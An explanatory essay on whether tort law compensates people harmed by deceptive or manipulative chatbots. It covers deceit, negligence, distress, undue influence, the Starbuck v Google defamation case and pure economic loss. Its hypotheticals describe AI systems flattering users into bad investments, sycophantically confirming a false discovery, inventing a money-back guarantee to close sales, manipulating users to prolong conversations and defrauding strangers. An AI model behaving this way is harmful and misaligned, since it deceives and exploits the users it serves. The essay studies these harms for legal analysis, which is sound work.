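# Harms from deceptive or manipulative AI that the law does not compensate

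## What tort law compensates, and four cases to test it on

Tort law allows a court to order one person to compensate another for a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. It covers road accidents, botched operations and libel, and potentially the harm that follows when a conversational AI model, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, deceives or manipulates its user. Manipulation means influencing someone through trickery, pressure or the use of a weakness instead of by giving reasons. The user may lose money, suffer mental injury, come to depend on the chatbot, or leave the conversation with a changed belief.

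Courts compensate only some kinds of harm. They are most cautious about financial loss without physical damage and mental harm without physical injury, the two kinds that talk most readily causes. The limits vary by country, and legislatures have filled some gaps with statutes.

### How a negligence claim works

Most claims about accidental harm are claims in negligence, the tort of causing harm by carelessness. The claimant must establish four things. First, the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause a particular kind of harm to a particular person. Second, the defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. Third, the breach caused the harm, which usually means the harm would not have happened without it. Fourth, the harm is actionable damage, a kind of harm the law accepts as sufficient basis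 for a claim.

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that two cleaning products are safe to mix, and the user breathes in the gas and damages a lung. The company may argue about how much testing was reasonable or whether the user ignored the warning on the bottle, but it will not dispute that a damaged lung is the kind of injury the law compensates. If the user believes the same answer but never mixes the products, the user has no claim, even though the company was just as careless.

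Textbooks tend to list damage last, but it works as a gate at the front. The UK Supreme Court's *Khan v Meadows* (2021) put it there expressly. Five of the seven justices recommended that judges work through six questions in order:

1. Is this kind of harm actionable in negligence at all?
2. Against which risks did the defendant have a duty to take care?
3. Did the defendant breach that duty?
4. Did the breach in fact cause the loss?
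5. Is this part of the loss connected closely enough with the subject of the duty?
6. Does anything else bar recovery, such as remoteness or the claimant's failure to limit the loss?

Fault comes up only at the third question. Lord Burrows agreed with the result but did not find the six questions helpful or necessary and set out seven of his own, so the sequence is not a fixed formula even in England.

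The facts of the case show how the second and fifth questions can reduce a claim. A doctor negligently led Ms Meadows to believe that she did not carry the gene for haemophilia. She later had a son with haemophilia and, unrelated to it, autism. She would have ended the pregnancy had she known about the haemophilia, so the doctor's mistake was a factual cause of all the extra costs of bringing him up. The doctor had to pay only for the costs that came from haemophilia, because that was the risk Ms Meadows had asked about. In cases of negligent advice or information, the UK Supreme Court looks for the risk that the advice was meant to address. That risk is hard to identify for a general chatbot, because people ask it about so many different subjects.

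A Canadian case about gambling machines, the Supreme Court of Canada's *Atlantic Lottery Corporation Inc. v. Babstock* (2020), comes closer to manipulation. Players in Newfoundland and Labrador wanted to sue the company responsible for licensing video lottery terminals there. They argued that the machines tricked people and that the company should have warned of risks including addiction and suicidal thoughts. But they did not try to show that any player had suffered harm or loss. Instead, they asked for the company's profits, which they put at 60 to 90 million dollars a year, according to *A Long Waive Goodbye*, a note on the case by the law firm MLT Aikins.

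The judges stopped the action before any trial. All nine agreed that a claimant cannot demand the defendant's profits in place of proving a wrong that caused damage. The court described "the mere creation of risk" as no wrong in itself, in a passage that another firm, Lenczner Slaght, reproduces. Five judges threw out the whole action, while four would have let the players continue with a claim for breach of contract. The ruling leaves open whether a diagnosed addiction would have counted as damage, since the players chose not to rely on one. It settles that, in Canada, a deceptive design gives nobody a claim in negligence until it causes harm that courts recognise.

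### Who answers for a chatbot

A chatbot cannot owe a duty of care. Legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that AI systems are classed as objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. When an object causes harm, courts look for a person who is responsible, such as the owner of a dog or the maker of a faulty kettle, and if they find none, the victim bears the loss.

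For a chatbot, the person is normally a company. It may be the developer, which builds the model, or the deployer, which offers it to users in a product or service, and sometimes one company is both. Claims Journal, an insurance news outlet, reported in July 2026 that Delaware officials had unveiled a plan to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. Even under that plan, the legal person would be the firm, and a claimant would sue it as one sues any other company.

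In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It covers only harm that nobody set out to cause. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, by Tom Whittaker, one of the experts who supported the work, summarises the result. A claimant with a contract looks there first, because the parties may have agreed who bears which risk. Without a contract, negligence is the main route. The developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The developer of a general-purpose model usually escapes liability for uses that it could not foresee, or that someone further down the chain did not test properly. A company cannot be vicariously liable for its chatbot in the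 way an employer is for an employee, because vicarious liability requires a wrong by another legal person.

SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that a company may be liable for a chatbot's false statements if it adopted them, authorised them or held them out as its own. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) is confident that existing English law can cope with AI. Its view does not bind courts, but they will probably give it some weight. Its legal statement applies existing rules and proposes no new ones, so if those rules do not compensate a kind of harm, finding the right company to sue will not change that.

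### The order of protection

How much fault a claimant must prove depends on what the defendant has harmed. Body and property get the most protection, since proof of carelessness is enough. Reputation is covered by a separate tort, defamation, whose rules differ considerably between countries. For money and peace of mind, protection is strongest when the harm is deliberate. Someone who lies to an investor is liable in deceit, the tort of causing loss through a statement that the speaker intends someone to rely on and either knows to be false or makes without caring whether it is true. American courts also award damages for severe distress that a person inflicts deliberately or recklessly through outrageous conduct.

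The law protects the same two interests much less against carelessness than against intentional wrongs. Courts restrict claims for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's own body or property. They also restrict claims for mental harm, and in many countries they require a recognised psychiatric illness. Both limits have exceptions, some of them large. The stronger protection depends on someone's intention, and when a chatbot causes the harm, it may be hard to find a person who had the necessary intention.

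Continental European systems rank interests similarly. The Principles of European Tort Law, a model text that a group of scholars wrote after comparing national systems, place life, bodily and mental integrity, dignity and liberty at the top. Property comes next, and pure economic interests may receive less protection still. In *Recovery for Economic Loss in the European Union*, Helmut Koziol also found that European systems protect pure economic interests less than personality or property, but he found no consistent method for deciding which losses qualify.

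The countries reach the ranking in different ways. *The scope of protection by tort law, liberal rights, pure economic loss* (2022) contrasts Germany, whose civil code lists the rights and interests that tort law protects, with France, whose code has no such list and leaves judges to set the limits. German claimants can therefore predict more easily whether the law covers a loss, while French claimants have more room to argue that it should cover a new kind. English judges make many of the same distinctions between losses when they decide whether a duty of care exists.

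### A chatbot harm that has a category

So far, the chatbot harms that most clearly fit an old tort are harms to reputation. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and film-maker from Tennessee, sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that he says its AI products generated between August and October 2025. According to these statements, among other things, he had a criminal record, had been accused of raping a minor, and had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of this is true. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the claim (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

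Under Delaware law, a defamation claimant must prove five things: the statement was defamatory, the defendant published it to a third party, it referred to the claimant, the third party could understand its defamatory character, and the claimant suffered injury. A public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Both sides accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that Starbuck was a public figure.

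Google challenged publication, malice and injury. On publication, Starbuck relied on two people who had approached him about things Google's AI had told them, and on the AI's own statement that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a machine he accused of constant fabrication. Adams replied that at this stage she had to ask only whether his account was possible. On malice, Starbuck alleged that Google's legal department had received two written notices before the first of the 22 statements, and that the AI had confessed to an engineered bias against him. The legal commentator Clay Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls this confession the "sensational" part of the case, a word Adams also used.

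The notices look like much better evidence, because a chatbot can produce a fluent account of its design, or a precise count of its users, without access to any record of either.

The argument about injury is the most relevant to other chatbot harms. Tennessee courts do not presume damage in defamation, and Google said that Starbuck had shown none. Adams held that Starbuck's distress was enough, since he described specific fears of an attack on himself or his family. Courts are slow to compensate distress on its own, but here it could support a claim because it came from an alleged violation of an interest that tort law already protects.

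Two things limit the ruling's reach. First, Google assumed, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on the point. Second, defamation protects the person the words are about, and it requires publication to a third party. If only Starbuck had read the 22 statements, they would not have been defamation, however false or frightening they were. English law also requires publication to a third party, but it is uncertain who counts as the publisher. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's account of the taskforce's statement, this depends heavily on the facts, but a company is more likely to count as a publisher if it reviews the output by hand or deploys the AI to publish statements in the course of business.

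### Outside every category, or only hard to prove

Starbuck may still lose. Adams warned that Starbuck could struggle to prove that third parties received the statements, and Starbuck's own lawyer conceded that someone would have to name and question the two people who approached him. The radio host Mark Walters has already lost a similar case against OpenAI in Georgia. After discovery, when each side must disclose its evidence, the judge there found that a reasonable reader in the circumstances would not have believed what ChatGPT had written about Walters. Warnings to users counted against him, and he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the output would probably be false.

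Walters claimed for a recognised kind of harm but could not prove his case. The Canadian gamblers lost at an earlier stage. The judges assumed that everything the gamblers alleged was true, including that the machines were deceptive, and still found no claim. More evidence would not have helped, because the gamblers had not alleged anything for which a court could award damages.

A claimant whose harm falls inside a recognized category can often reach discovery and see what the company knew. If the harm falls outside every category, the case can end before the company hands over any documents. Better access to chat logs, or a rule that makes the company disprove causation, would help someone in Walters's position, but for a harm that no tort covers, a court or legislature would have to create a new ground of claim.

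### Four cases

We can apply these distinctions to four invented people, each an adult who used a chatbot that a company offers to the public. We assume for now that each can prove every fact given here, so the only question is whether tort law compensates that kind of harm.

The investor has $40,000 in savings. Over three weeks, a chatbot flatters the investor's judgement and presses for a quick decision, until the investor moves all the savings into an investment. The investor loses $30,000.

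The companion user talks to a chatbot for five hours a day and has lost friends and given up a course of study. No doctor has diagnosed any illness.

Over many conversations, the deluded user comes to believe in a great discovery that the chatbot keeps confirming. The discovery is false. The user loses a job over it and is badly distressed but not physically injured.

The voter has one conversation with a chatbot about an election. Some of what it tells the voter is false, and the voter changes sides.

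## Deception and manipulation that no person intended

Each of the four users would have a better claim if somebody had tricked them on purpose. Someone who deliberately lies to or torments another person usually has to pay for the lost savings or distress that result, but a company that was merely careless often does not. In these cases a model produced the flattery and false statements, and we can assume that nobody at the company wanted it to. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, but judges mostly require it.

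### What deception and manipulation are

In the usual narrow sense, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to believe something false, so honest mistakes do not count. AI researchers often use the word more broadly, saying that a system deceives people if it regularly gives them false beliefs because this helps it reach some goal, whether or not anyone planned it.

Manipulation does not require a falsehood, so it is harder to distinguish from ordinary persuasion. A manipulator interferes with how a person makes a choice, while someone who persuades gives reasons or makes an offer and leaves the person free to weigh these and say no. Someone who coerces leaves the victim no acceptable alternative, but the victim knows what is happening.

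In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that manipulation interferes with people's decisions because it is secret. They define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it.

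Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that people often manipulate openly. A parent may openly use guilt to get a child to visit, for example, and the child may see exactly what the parent is doing. Klenk argues that manipulation is instead always careless, meaning that the manipulator wants a result and does not care whether the method gives the other person good reasons for it. The 2025 book *Manipulation*, by Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein, treats manipulation as trickery that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberate choice. This account can cover both hidden and open tricks.

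These accounts apply different tests to a true but frightening sales pitch. Suppose a home-security company's chatbot tells a customer, accurately, how many burglaries there were nearby last year, describes one in which the intruders hurt the owner, and asks for an order tonight. If the facts leave no false impression, there is no deception. For Susser and colleagues, much depends on how the system chose the story, which the customer cannot see. If it picked the violent one because it had inferred that the customer lives alone, the influence is hidden and exploits a weakness, but if every customer gets the same story, it is hard to call the influence covert. On Sunstein's account, it matters whether the fear informs the customer's thinking or crowds it out, and reasonable people will disagree about that, as they do about graphic pictures on cigarette packets.

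Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is different because the answers it produces may well be false. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. This may be why the model repeatedly told the deluded user that the discovery was real. The user believed this false claim and could not easily tell that the praise came from a general habit of agreeing. But nobody deceived the user in the narrow sense, because no human wanted anyone to believe in the discovery.

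Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to prolong conversations, and the chatbot learns to ask a personal question whenever the user says goodnight. The company wanted long conversations, but it did not choose this method and may not know about it. This comes close to manipulation on all three accounts. Klenk's fits best, because a company that rewards a model for time spent, and checks nothing else, does not care whether users have good reasons to stay.

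Klenk distinguishes a firm that uses technology to manipulate from technology that is itself the manipulator. He thinks the secrecy account is wrong to allow for accidental manipulation. On his own account, a manipulator must aim at something, but a firm could meet that condition without aiming at harm or knowing which trick the model will use. It could therefore manipulate people without any of the states of mind that the intentional torts require.

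### Deceit

To win a claim for deceit in England, a claimant must prove that the defendant made a false statement without believing it, intended the claimant to rely on it, and so caused the claimant a loss. American courts also require that the reliance was justifiable. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords settled what "without believing it" means. The directors of a tramway company had told investors that the company had the right to use steam power. They honestly assumed that the Board of Trade would consent, but it refused. A shareholder sued them for fraud and lost. The judges held that a careless false statement is not fraud if the speaker honestly believed it.

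Suppose a company's chatbot tells an investor that a fund has never had a losing year. The statement is false, and the investor relies on it and loses $30,000. But the investor cannot point to anyone who believed the statement was false, or didn't care whether it was true, and intended the investor to act on it. Nobody at the company read the statement, so nobody there had any belief about whether it was true.

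The flattery and the pressure do not support the investor's claim either, because deceit requires a false statement. The home-security company could deliberately frighten customers with accurate burglary figures without committing deceit.

### Intentional infliction of distress

Under section 46 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute that many courts follow, a person is liable for intentionally or recklessly causing severe emotional harm through extreme and outrageous conduct. A reckless person knows of a serious risk, or of facts that make it obvious, and fails to take a precaution whose burden would be small compared with the risk. An American claimant therefore does not need to show that anyone intended the harm.

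The English tort began with a practical joke in *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897). Downton told Mrs Wilkinson that her husband had been badly injured in an accident and wanted her to fetch him. The story was false, and the shock made her ill for weeks. She recovered the train fares of the people she had sent to help as damages for deceit. She also recovered £100 for her illness, although no tort then known covered it. The judge treated Downton as having intended harm because such a message was so likely to cause it.

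The UK Supreme Court narrowed this tort in *Rhodes v OPO* (2015). The pianist James Rhodes had written a memoir about the sexual abuse he suffered as a child, and his former wife tried to stop publication because reading it might harm their vulnerable son. The court set out three elements:

- The defendant directed words or conduct at the claimant without justification or reasonable excuse.
- The defendant intended to cause physical harm or severe mental or emotional distress.
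- The claimant suffered physical harm or a recognised psychiatric illness.

Recklessness is not enough for liability. Judges may infer from the facts that someone actually intended harm, but they may no longer attribute that intention to a defendant just because harm was likely. Rhodes could publish his book because he had addressed it to the public and did not intend to distress his son.

In England, the deluded user's claim would fail for lack of intention, and also because no doctor has diagnosed an illness. In the United States, the lack of a diagnosis might not defeat the claim if the distress was severe. But the user would still have to show that someone at the company was at least reckless and that this person's conduct was outrageous. It would be hard to persuade a judge that releasing an overly agreeable chatbot meets that standard.

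### Undue influence

Undue influence is a ground on which courts undo gifts and contracts, not a tort. It is the closest that English and American judges have come to a general rule against manipulation. In England, if a claimant placed trust and confidence in someone and then entered into a transaction with them that calls for explanation, courts presume undue influence unless the other party shows that the claimant acted freely.

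The claimant does not have to prove bad intentions. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood and given its superior most of her property. The judges did not think the superior had acted selfishly, but they thought the woman could have recovered what was left of it if she had asked in time. A majority held that she had waited too long.

This makes undue influence more promising than deceit against a well-meaning company, but the claimant needs a transaction to undo, usually one with the party who had the influence. If the company that runs the chatbot also sold the investment, the investor could argue that three weeks of reliance on the chatbot amounted to trust in the company. If a stranger sold it, the claim would generally fail unless the stranger had some notice that something was wrong. Even if the claim succeeded, the investor would get the transaction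 reversed, not damages for what followed from it. The companion user might at best recover some subscription fees, but nothing for the lost friends or the abandoned course of study. The voter made no transaction to undo.

### Ramakrishnan's argument

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a professor at Yale Law School, calls the result the "remedial black-hole problem". Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writes mainly about the liability of developers under American law. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

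1. Tort law protects people's bodies and property through a general duty to take care. It protects them from fraud and distress mainly through torts that require intention.
2. Only a legal person can commit a tort, and a model is not a legal person.
3. The people at the developer were careless, but they did not intend the fraud or the distress.
4. A careless person is liable for someone else's lost money or distress only in narrow circumstances, and these are absent.
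5. So the victim has no claim against anyone.

Ramakrishnan thinks that a system that can pursue ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. The second step of his argument relies only on the fact that nobody can sue a model, not on the idea that a model cannot intend anything. More capable models will therefore not close the gap, because nobody could sue even a model that planned a fraud over several weeks.

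Ramakrishnan's first example is an AI sales agent whose developer was negligent. The agent malfunctions and defrauds a consumer. In a variant, a user tells a model to keep an online business profitable, and the model defrauds an innocent person to do so. The developer has caused only financial loss. Under a rule that Ramakrishnan illustrates with *Ultramares*, a 1931 New York decision, a careless person does not have to pay for such a loss unless they have a special relationship to the victim.

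Ramakrishnan imagines that he is a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. One of the parrots escapes and says seemingly intelligent things about the markets. Somebody buys shares because of what it said and loses money. The trainer owes nothing, even if he could easily have foreseen the loss. Intuitively, a company whose model defrauds people is in a very different position, but Ramakrishnan finds nothing in the existing rules that distinguishes the two cases.

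The comparison makes those rules look slightly worse than they are. The trainer did not offer the parrot to the public as an adviser or charge a monthly fee for it. A company that does these things has some relationship with its users, and a user may be able to establish a legal duty based on that relationship. The comparison fits better when someone loses money to another person's AI agent and has never dealt with the developer.

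In the third example, a model has highly sexualised conversations with a minor, who suffers severe emotional distress. American courts allow negligence claims for distress in a few situations, such as when the claimant saw a close relative killed or was in physical danger. They also allow some claims within special relationships, like the one between an undertaker and a dead person's family, but they have rarely counted the relationship between a business and its customers as one of these. Ramakrishnan cites a 2011 case in which a New Jersey court refused to let vegetarians recover for distress after a restaurant served them food containing meat.

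This example depends heavily on the company having been no worse than careless. Section 46 covers reckless conduct, so a company that had internal reports of its model flirting with children and left it running might well be liable in the United States. The gap remains for a minor who can show only that the company should have tested more.

### Treating the model like an employee

An employer is liable for the torts that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Ramakrishnan accepts that many of these victims could recover damages if companies were liable for their models in the same way. He also sees little conceptual difficulty in saying that a model has done what would be an intentional tort if a human did it.

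English law does not currently allow this, according to the UKJT's legal statement, because a model is not a legal person. An employer may still be liable if a human employee misuses an AI tool. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) explains that the taskforce published the statement on 7 July 2026 with the support of the Ministry of Justice, and that the taskforce's chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales. Whittaker notes that courts have cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. The AI statement leaves out several areas, including data protection, competition law and the use of AI by public authorities.

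The Law Gazette reports that Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, discussed two possible "liability gaps": harm that occurs although everyone behaved reasonably, and harm whose cause nobody can prove. The victims Ramakrishnan describes can prove both carelessness and causation, so they fall into neither gap, but their claims still fail.

After a public consultation, the drafters added a discussion of a related rule, non-delegable duty. Someone who owes such a duty remains responsible for a task even after handing it to a contractor. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) traces the test for such a duty to *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a pupil suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson that the council had outsourced. The statement gives the example of an NHS hospital trust that buys a diagnostic tool. According to A&O Shearman's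 *AI liability*, if a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even though it took all reasonable steps. The trust could then ask the developer to share the cost.

A hospital that gave its patients a therapy chatbot could owe them a non-delegable duty. Someone who chose a companion chatbot on the open market is much less likely to be owed one. Such duties are rare, and Bishop and Richards-Gaskin give prisons, care homes and schools as places where they may arise. Even where the duty exists, it determines who is liable for the harm, and does not make distress or lost money compensable if the court would otherwise refuse compensation.

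Even if judges were willing to extend vicarious liability to models, it would not cover some cases. Ramakrishnan imagines a user sending an agent to buy party supplies, and the agent defrauding a stranger in an unrelated conversation along the way. An employer would not normally be liable if an employee did this. A developer also does not control a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computer, so it would be hard to argue that the model is working for the developer.

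He adds that vicarious liability focuses the judge on the wrong conduct. Suppose a user tells one of a company's models something that suggests a risk of suicide, and a week later a different model, with no record of that conversation, gives the user dangerous information. Both models may have behaved reasonably given the information they had, but the company arguably did not, since it could have monitored both conversations.

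### Making the statement the company's own

Another solution is to treat the chatbot's words as the deployer's. If a shop puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers, the shop looks like the speaker. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the taskforce thinks a court would probably agree, because a business may imply that the information and facilities on its site have its authority. But Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that there is no English legal authority yet on whether an AI system can make a statement on a person's behalf.

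A&O Shearman reports the taskforce's view that the model's developer is unlikely to count as making a statement to the chatbot's users. A provider is also less likely to count as making one if it clearly labels the output as AI-generated and says that nobody reviews it. The provider may still imply something about how it developed or tested the tool, and a user could try to sue over that.

The gap is considerably narrower for Ramakrishnan's sales agent, at least in England. A customer who buys from a business after its chatbot has misled them may be able to claim damages under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 without proving fraud. To avoid liability, the business must show that it had reasonable grounds to believe what the chatbot said. But the customer needs a contract with that business. A stranger whom an agent incidentally defrauds may have none, and the investor has none with the chatbot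 company if the fund belongs to someone else.

Even if a court attributes a chatbot's statements to a company, a claimant suing for deceit must still prove that someone was dishonest. In the English case *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent made misleading statements about a bungalow without knowing that it had structural problems. The owner knew about the problems but did not know what the agent was saying. The buyer could not combine the agent's words with the owner's knowledge to establish fraud. A company whose engineers know a fact, and whose chatbot states the opposite, is in much the same position as the owner.

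### A company that knew

Sometimes a person at the company will have known enough to support a claim in deceit. The taskforce, quoted by Enyo Law, accepts that deceit by chatbot is possible, but "only if the AI developer or user intended" the false output or was reckless about its truth. That person must also have intended someone to believe it. The developer or user need not have read the particular sentence, but A&O Shearman explains that there must be enough human involvement in the chatbot's parameters, objectives or deployment.

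The case is easy when a manager instructs a sales chatbot to tell every customer that only two items are left while the warehouse is full, because the manager has lied through the chatbot. A developer that only knows its models sometimes state falsehoods is much harder to sue. If it warns users that answers may be wrong, it is not telling them that any given answer is true, even if one could say that it does not care whether the answer is true. According to Slaughter and May's summary of the taskforce's view, someone who simply passes on AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, probably has no responsibility for its accuracy.

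The cases worth arguing over fall between deliberate and unintended deception. Suppose a company rewards its chatbot for closing sales, and the chatbot starts promising customers a money-back guarantee that doesn't exist. At first nobody at the company knows. Then fifty customers complain about the guarantee, and the managers read the complaints but leave the chatbot alone because sales are up. They now know the chatbot is making a false promise and want customers to act on it, which is close to ordinary fraud.

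However, the company holds the complaints, and a claimant needs similar evidence to begin a fraud claim. In England, a barrister may not allege fraud without credible material to support it, and American federal courts require claimants to describe the circumstances of an alleged fraud in detail.

German law is slightly more open to claims for unintended deception. Under section 826 of the civil code, a person who intentionally harms someone in a way that offends good morals must pay for the damage, including purely financial damage. Intent here includes seeing the harm as possible and accepting it. German courts also treat sellers as deceitful if they make assertions "into the blue", with no basis for them. A chatbot that invents answers fits that description fairly well, but the claimant would still have to show that someone at the company accepted the harm.

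### Doing without a real intention

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that liability for harm caused by AI programs should not require proof that a person intended it. They start from the view, which Ramakrishnan rejects, that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depends on intention, companies that use such programs may escape it, and Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with an AI one. They propose that judges presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They also propose that where the law requires knowledge, recklessness or purpose from a human, the people who design, maintain and deploy a program should instead be held to a standard of reasonable care.

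To protect free speech, American courts often require proof of a guilty mind before they punish what someone says, because people who fear liability for honest mistakes may say nothing at all. That reason does not apply to a program, because it has no liberty to protect and fear does not silence it.

This would change the outcome for the investor, because the company would be liable if reasonable testing would have caught the false claim about the fund. The UKJT says that deceit under current English law requires human knowledge, belief or recklessness, so an English court would have to depart from settled law to reach the same result. *Rhodes* is a further obstacle to claims for distress, because the judges refused to attribute an intention that the defendant did not have.

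Ayres and Balkin present both remedies as familiar techniques, but the American support for their presumption is weaker than it appears. The *Restatement* passage they cite covers consequences that a person knows are certain or substantially certain, which is a much higher standard than foreseeability. A company can foresee that its chatbot will mislead some investor about a fund without being substantially certain that it will mislead a particular investor.

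Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose a more selective approach that would weigh a set of factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule, without making the system a legal person. They rely on experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in their goals and formed their own strategies. A sales agent's planned fraud would presumably count as intentional more easily than a chatbot's agreement with whatever the deluded user said.

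Ayres and Balkin develop their proposal for defamation and copyright, and it suits defamation well. Private people in the United States can already sue over careless defamatory falsehoods, so applying a standard of reasonable care to claims by public figures would be a fairly small change. Fraud is different because judges have reasons unrelated to free speech to limit claims for lost money. A dishonest salesman can lie to a few dozen people in a week, but a faulty model can repeat one falsehood to everyone who asks, and a company that had to pay for every resulting loss could not estimate the total in advance.

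## Pure economic loss and why the law limits it

If the investor cannot prove that anyone at the company was dishonest, they could sue for carelessness instead. That claim is difficult because the loss is purely economic. The investor lost $30,000 but suffered no injury or property damage. Claimants can usually recover consequential loss, which is financial loss that follows from injury to their own body or damage to their own property. An example is the month's wages someone misses because a careless driver broke their leg.

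### One power cut, three losses

An English case, *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), shows how fine the distinction can be. Contractors digging up a road in Birmingham cut the electricity cable to a steel factory, which then had no power for more than fourteen hours. Workers had to pour out the metal in the furnace before it set solid, which reduced its value. The factory would also have had time for four more batches, called melts, before the power returned. It claimed three sums:

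| Loss | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the metal in the furnace | £368 | Recoverable as property damage |
| Profit on that metal | £400 | Recoverable as consequential loss |
| Profit on four later melts | £1,767 | Not recoverable: pure economic loss |

The contractors admitted negligence and disputed only the amount. The trial judge awarded the full £2,535, but the Court of Appeal cut this to £768 by two votes to one. It allowed the £400 because that loss followed from damage to the factory's metal, and refused the £1,767 because that loss followed from damage to a cable that belonged to someone else. Yet both sums were lost profit on steel, the same mistake caused both, and the contractors could have foreseen one as easily as the other. Lord Justice Edmund Davies dissented and would have awarded both.

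The deluded user's lost wages raise the same problem. If the user had lost the job because of a psychiatric illness that the law treats as an injury, the wages would be consequential loss. Without such an illness, they are pure economic loss, even though the amount lost is the same. The same distinction applies to the fees that the companion user paid for an abandoned course.

### Do the reasons fit a chatbot?

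Lord Denning, in the majority in *Spartan Steel*, openly treated the question as one of policy. He thought people accept power cuts as an ordinary risk of life. Some insure against them or buy a generator, and most make up the lost work the next day. He argued that if everyone affected could sue, there would be no end of claims, some of them inflated. He thought it better for many people to bear a small loss each than for one contractor to bear the total. This reasoning is sensible for a cut cable, but the investor cannot make up a $30,000 loss with a day's extra work.

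The best-known general argument for the rule comes from a New York case, *Ultramares v Touche* (1931). A firm of accountants had certified that a rubber importer was worth over a million dollars when it was insolvent. The accountants supplied 32 copies of the balance sheet, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders but without knowing which ones. A lender relied on a copy and lost its money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the negligence claim because he feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he allowed the lender a new trial for fraud, because accountants who certify something they do not know to be true may not honestly believe it.

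The fear of indeterminate liability mostly disappears when a chatbot talks to one identified user. The company has an account for that user and usually a record of what the chatbot wrote and when, which is much more than the accountants in *Ultramares* knew about the lender. The company may also know the amount at stake, because someone who discusses an investment for three weeks is likely to mention how much money they have.

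The fear of excessive liability is more reasonable when a chatbot talks to millions of people. A comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* says that economic losses spread easily because "a single negligent utterance can cause economic loss to thousands of people", and their losses may then cause losses to others. Judge Carolyn Kuhl relied on this passage in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2024), when she ruled against four school districts. Suppose that two million people ask a chatbot about a fund, it gives them all the same false reassurance, and one in a thousand invests and loses $30,000. If the company were liable for these losses, it would owe 2,000 people a total of $60 million for what might be a single error in training.

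But a loss of $60 million is determinate, even though it is large. If the same chatbot had told two million people that two cleaning products were safe to mix, and 2,000 of them had damaged a lung, nobody would suggest that the number of victims should excuse the company from paying. Financial loss is different mainly because it spreads to other people. The investor stops paying rent to a landlord, a cousin copies the investment, and a blogger repeats what the chatbot wrote about the fund. Judges could exclude most of these further losses by limiting claims to people who had the conversation themselves. The company would still not know how much each of them might invest, and the chatbot gives the same answer to a user with $5 million as to a user with $50.

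Another reason for the rule is that people can deal with financial risk by contract. In *Robins Dry Dock v Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a steamship's propeller, and the businessmen who had hired the ship lost two weeks' use of it. The US Supreme Court refused to make the dock pay them. The businessmen did not own the ship, and they lost money only because of their contract with its owner. People in that position can bargain in advance over who pays if the ship is late.

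Many businesses that use AI can protect themselves by contract. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considered an AI tool that wrongly predicts a commodity's price and leads a company into a losing trade. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's summary of the taskforce's consultation draft, the chain of contracts will often decide who pays in commercial settings, so negligence claims may be rare. A trading company can negotiate a warranty that the tool will reach a certain accuracy, but an ordinary user has to accept the provider's standard terms. The provider can fairly reply that a $20 monthly subscription does not include insurance for the user's savings. However, the subscription does not include medical insurance either, and the provider would still have to pay if its negligence damaged the user's lung.

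Many lawyers also think that money deserves less protection than bodies and physical property. This is easy to accept for bodies but harder to explain for property. If a careless van driver had destroyed the investor's $30,000 car, the investor could have claimed its value, yet many people would rather lose a car than three quarters of their savings. The strength of this argument does not depend on whether one user loses money or a million do.

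Economists add that one person's loss is often another's gain. While the factory in Birmingham stood idle, a competitor may have sold the steel instead, in which case the country as a whole lost less than £1,767. If damages are meant to make people take the right amount of care, they should arguably reflect the net loss to society. *Pure Economic Loss* (Olusoga-Tinubi, 2018) assesses the efficiency of the English rules by comparing them with the views of Richard Posner, an American judge and leading figure in the economic study of law.

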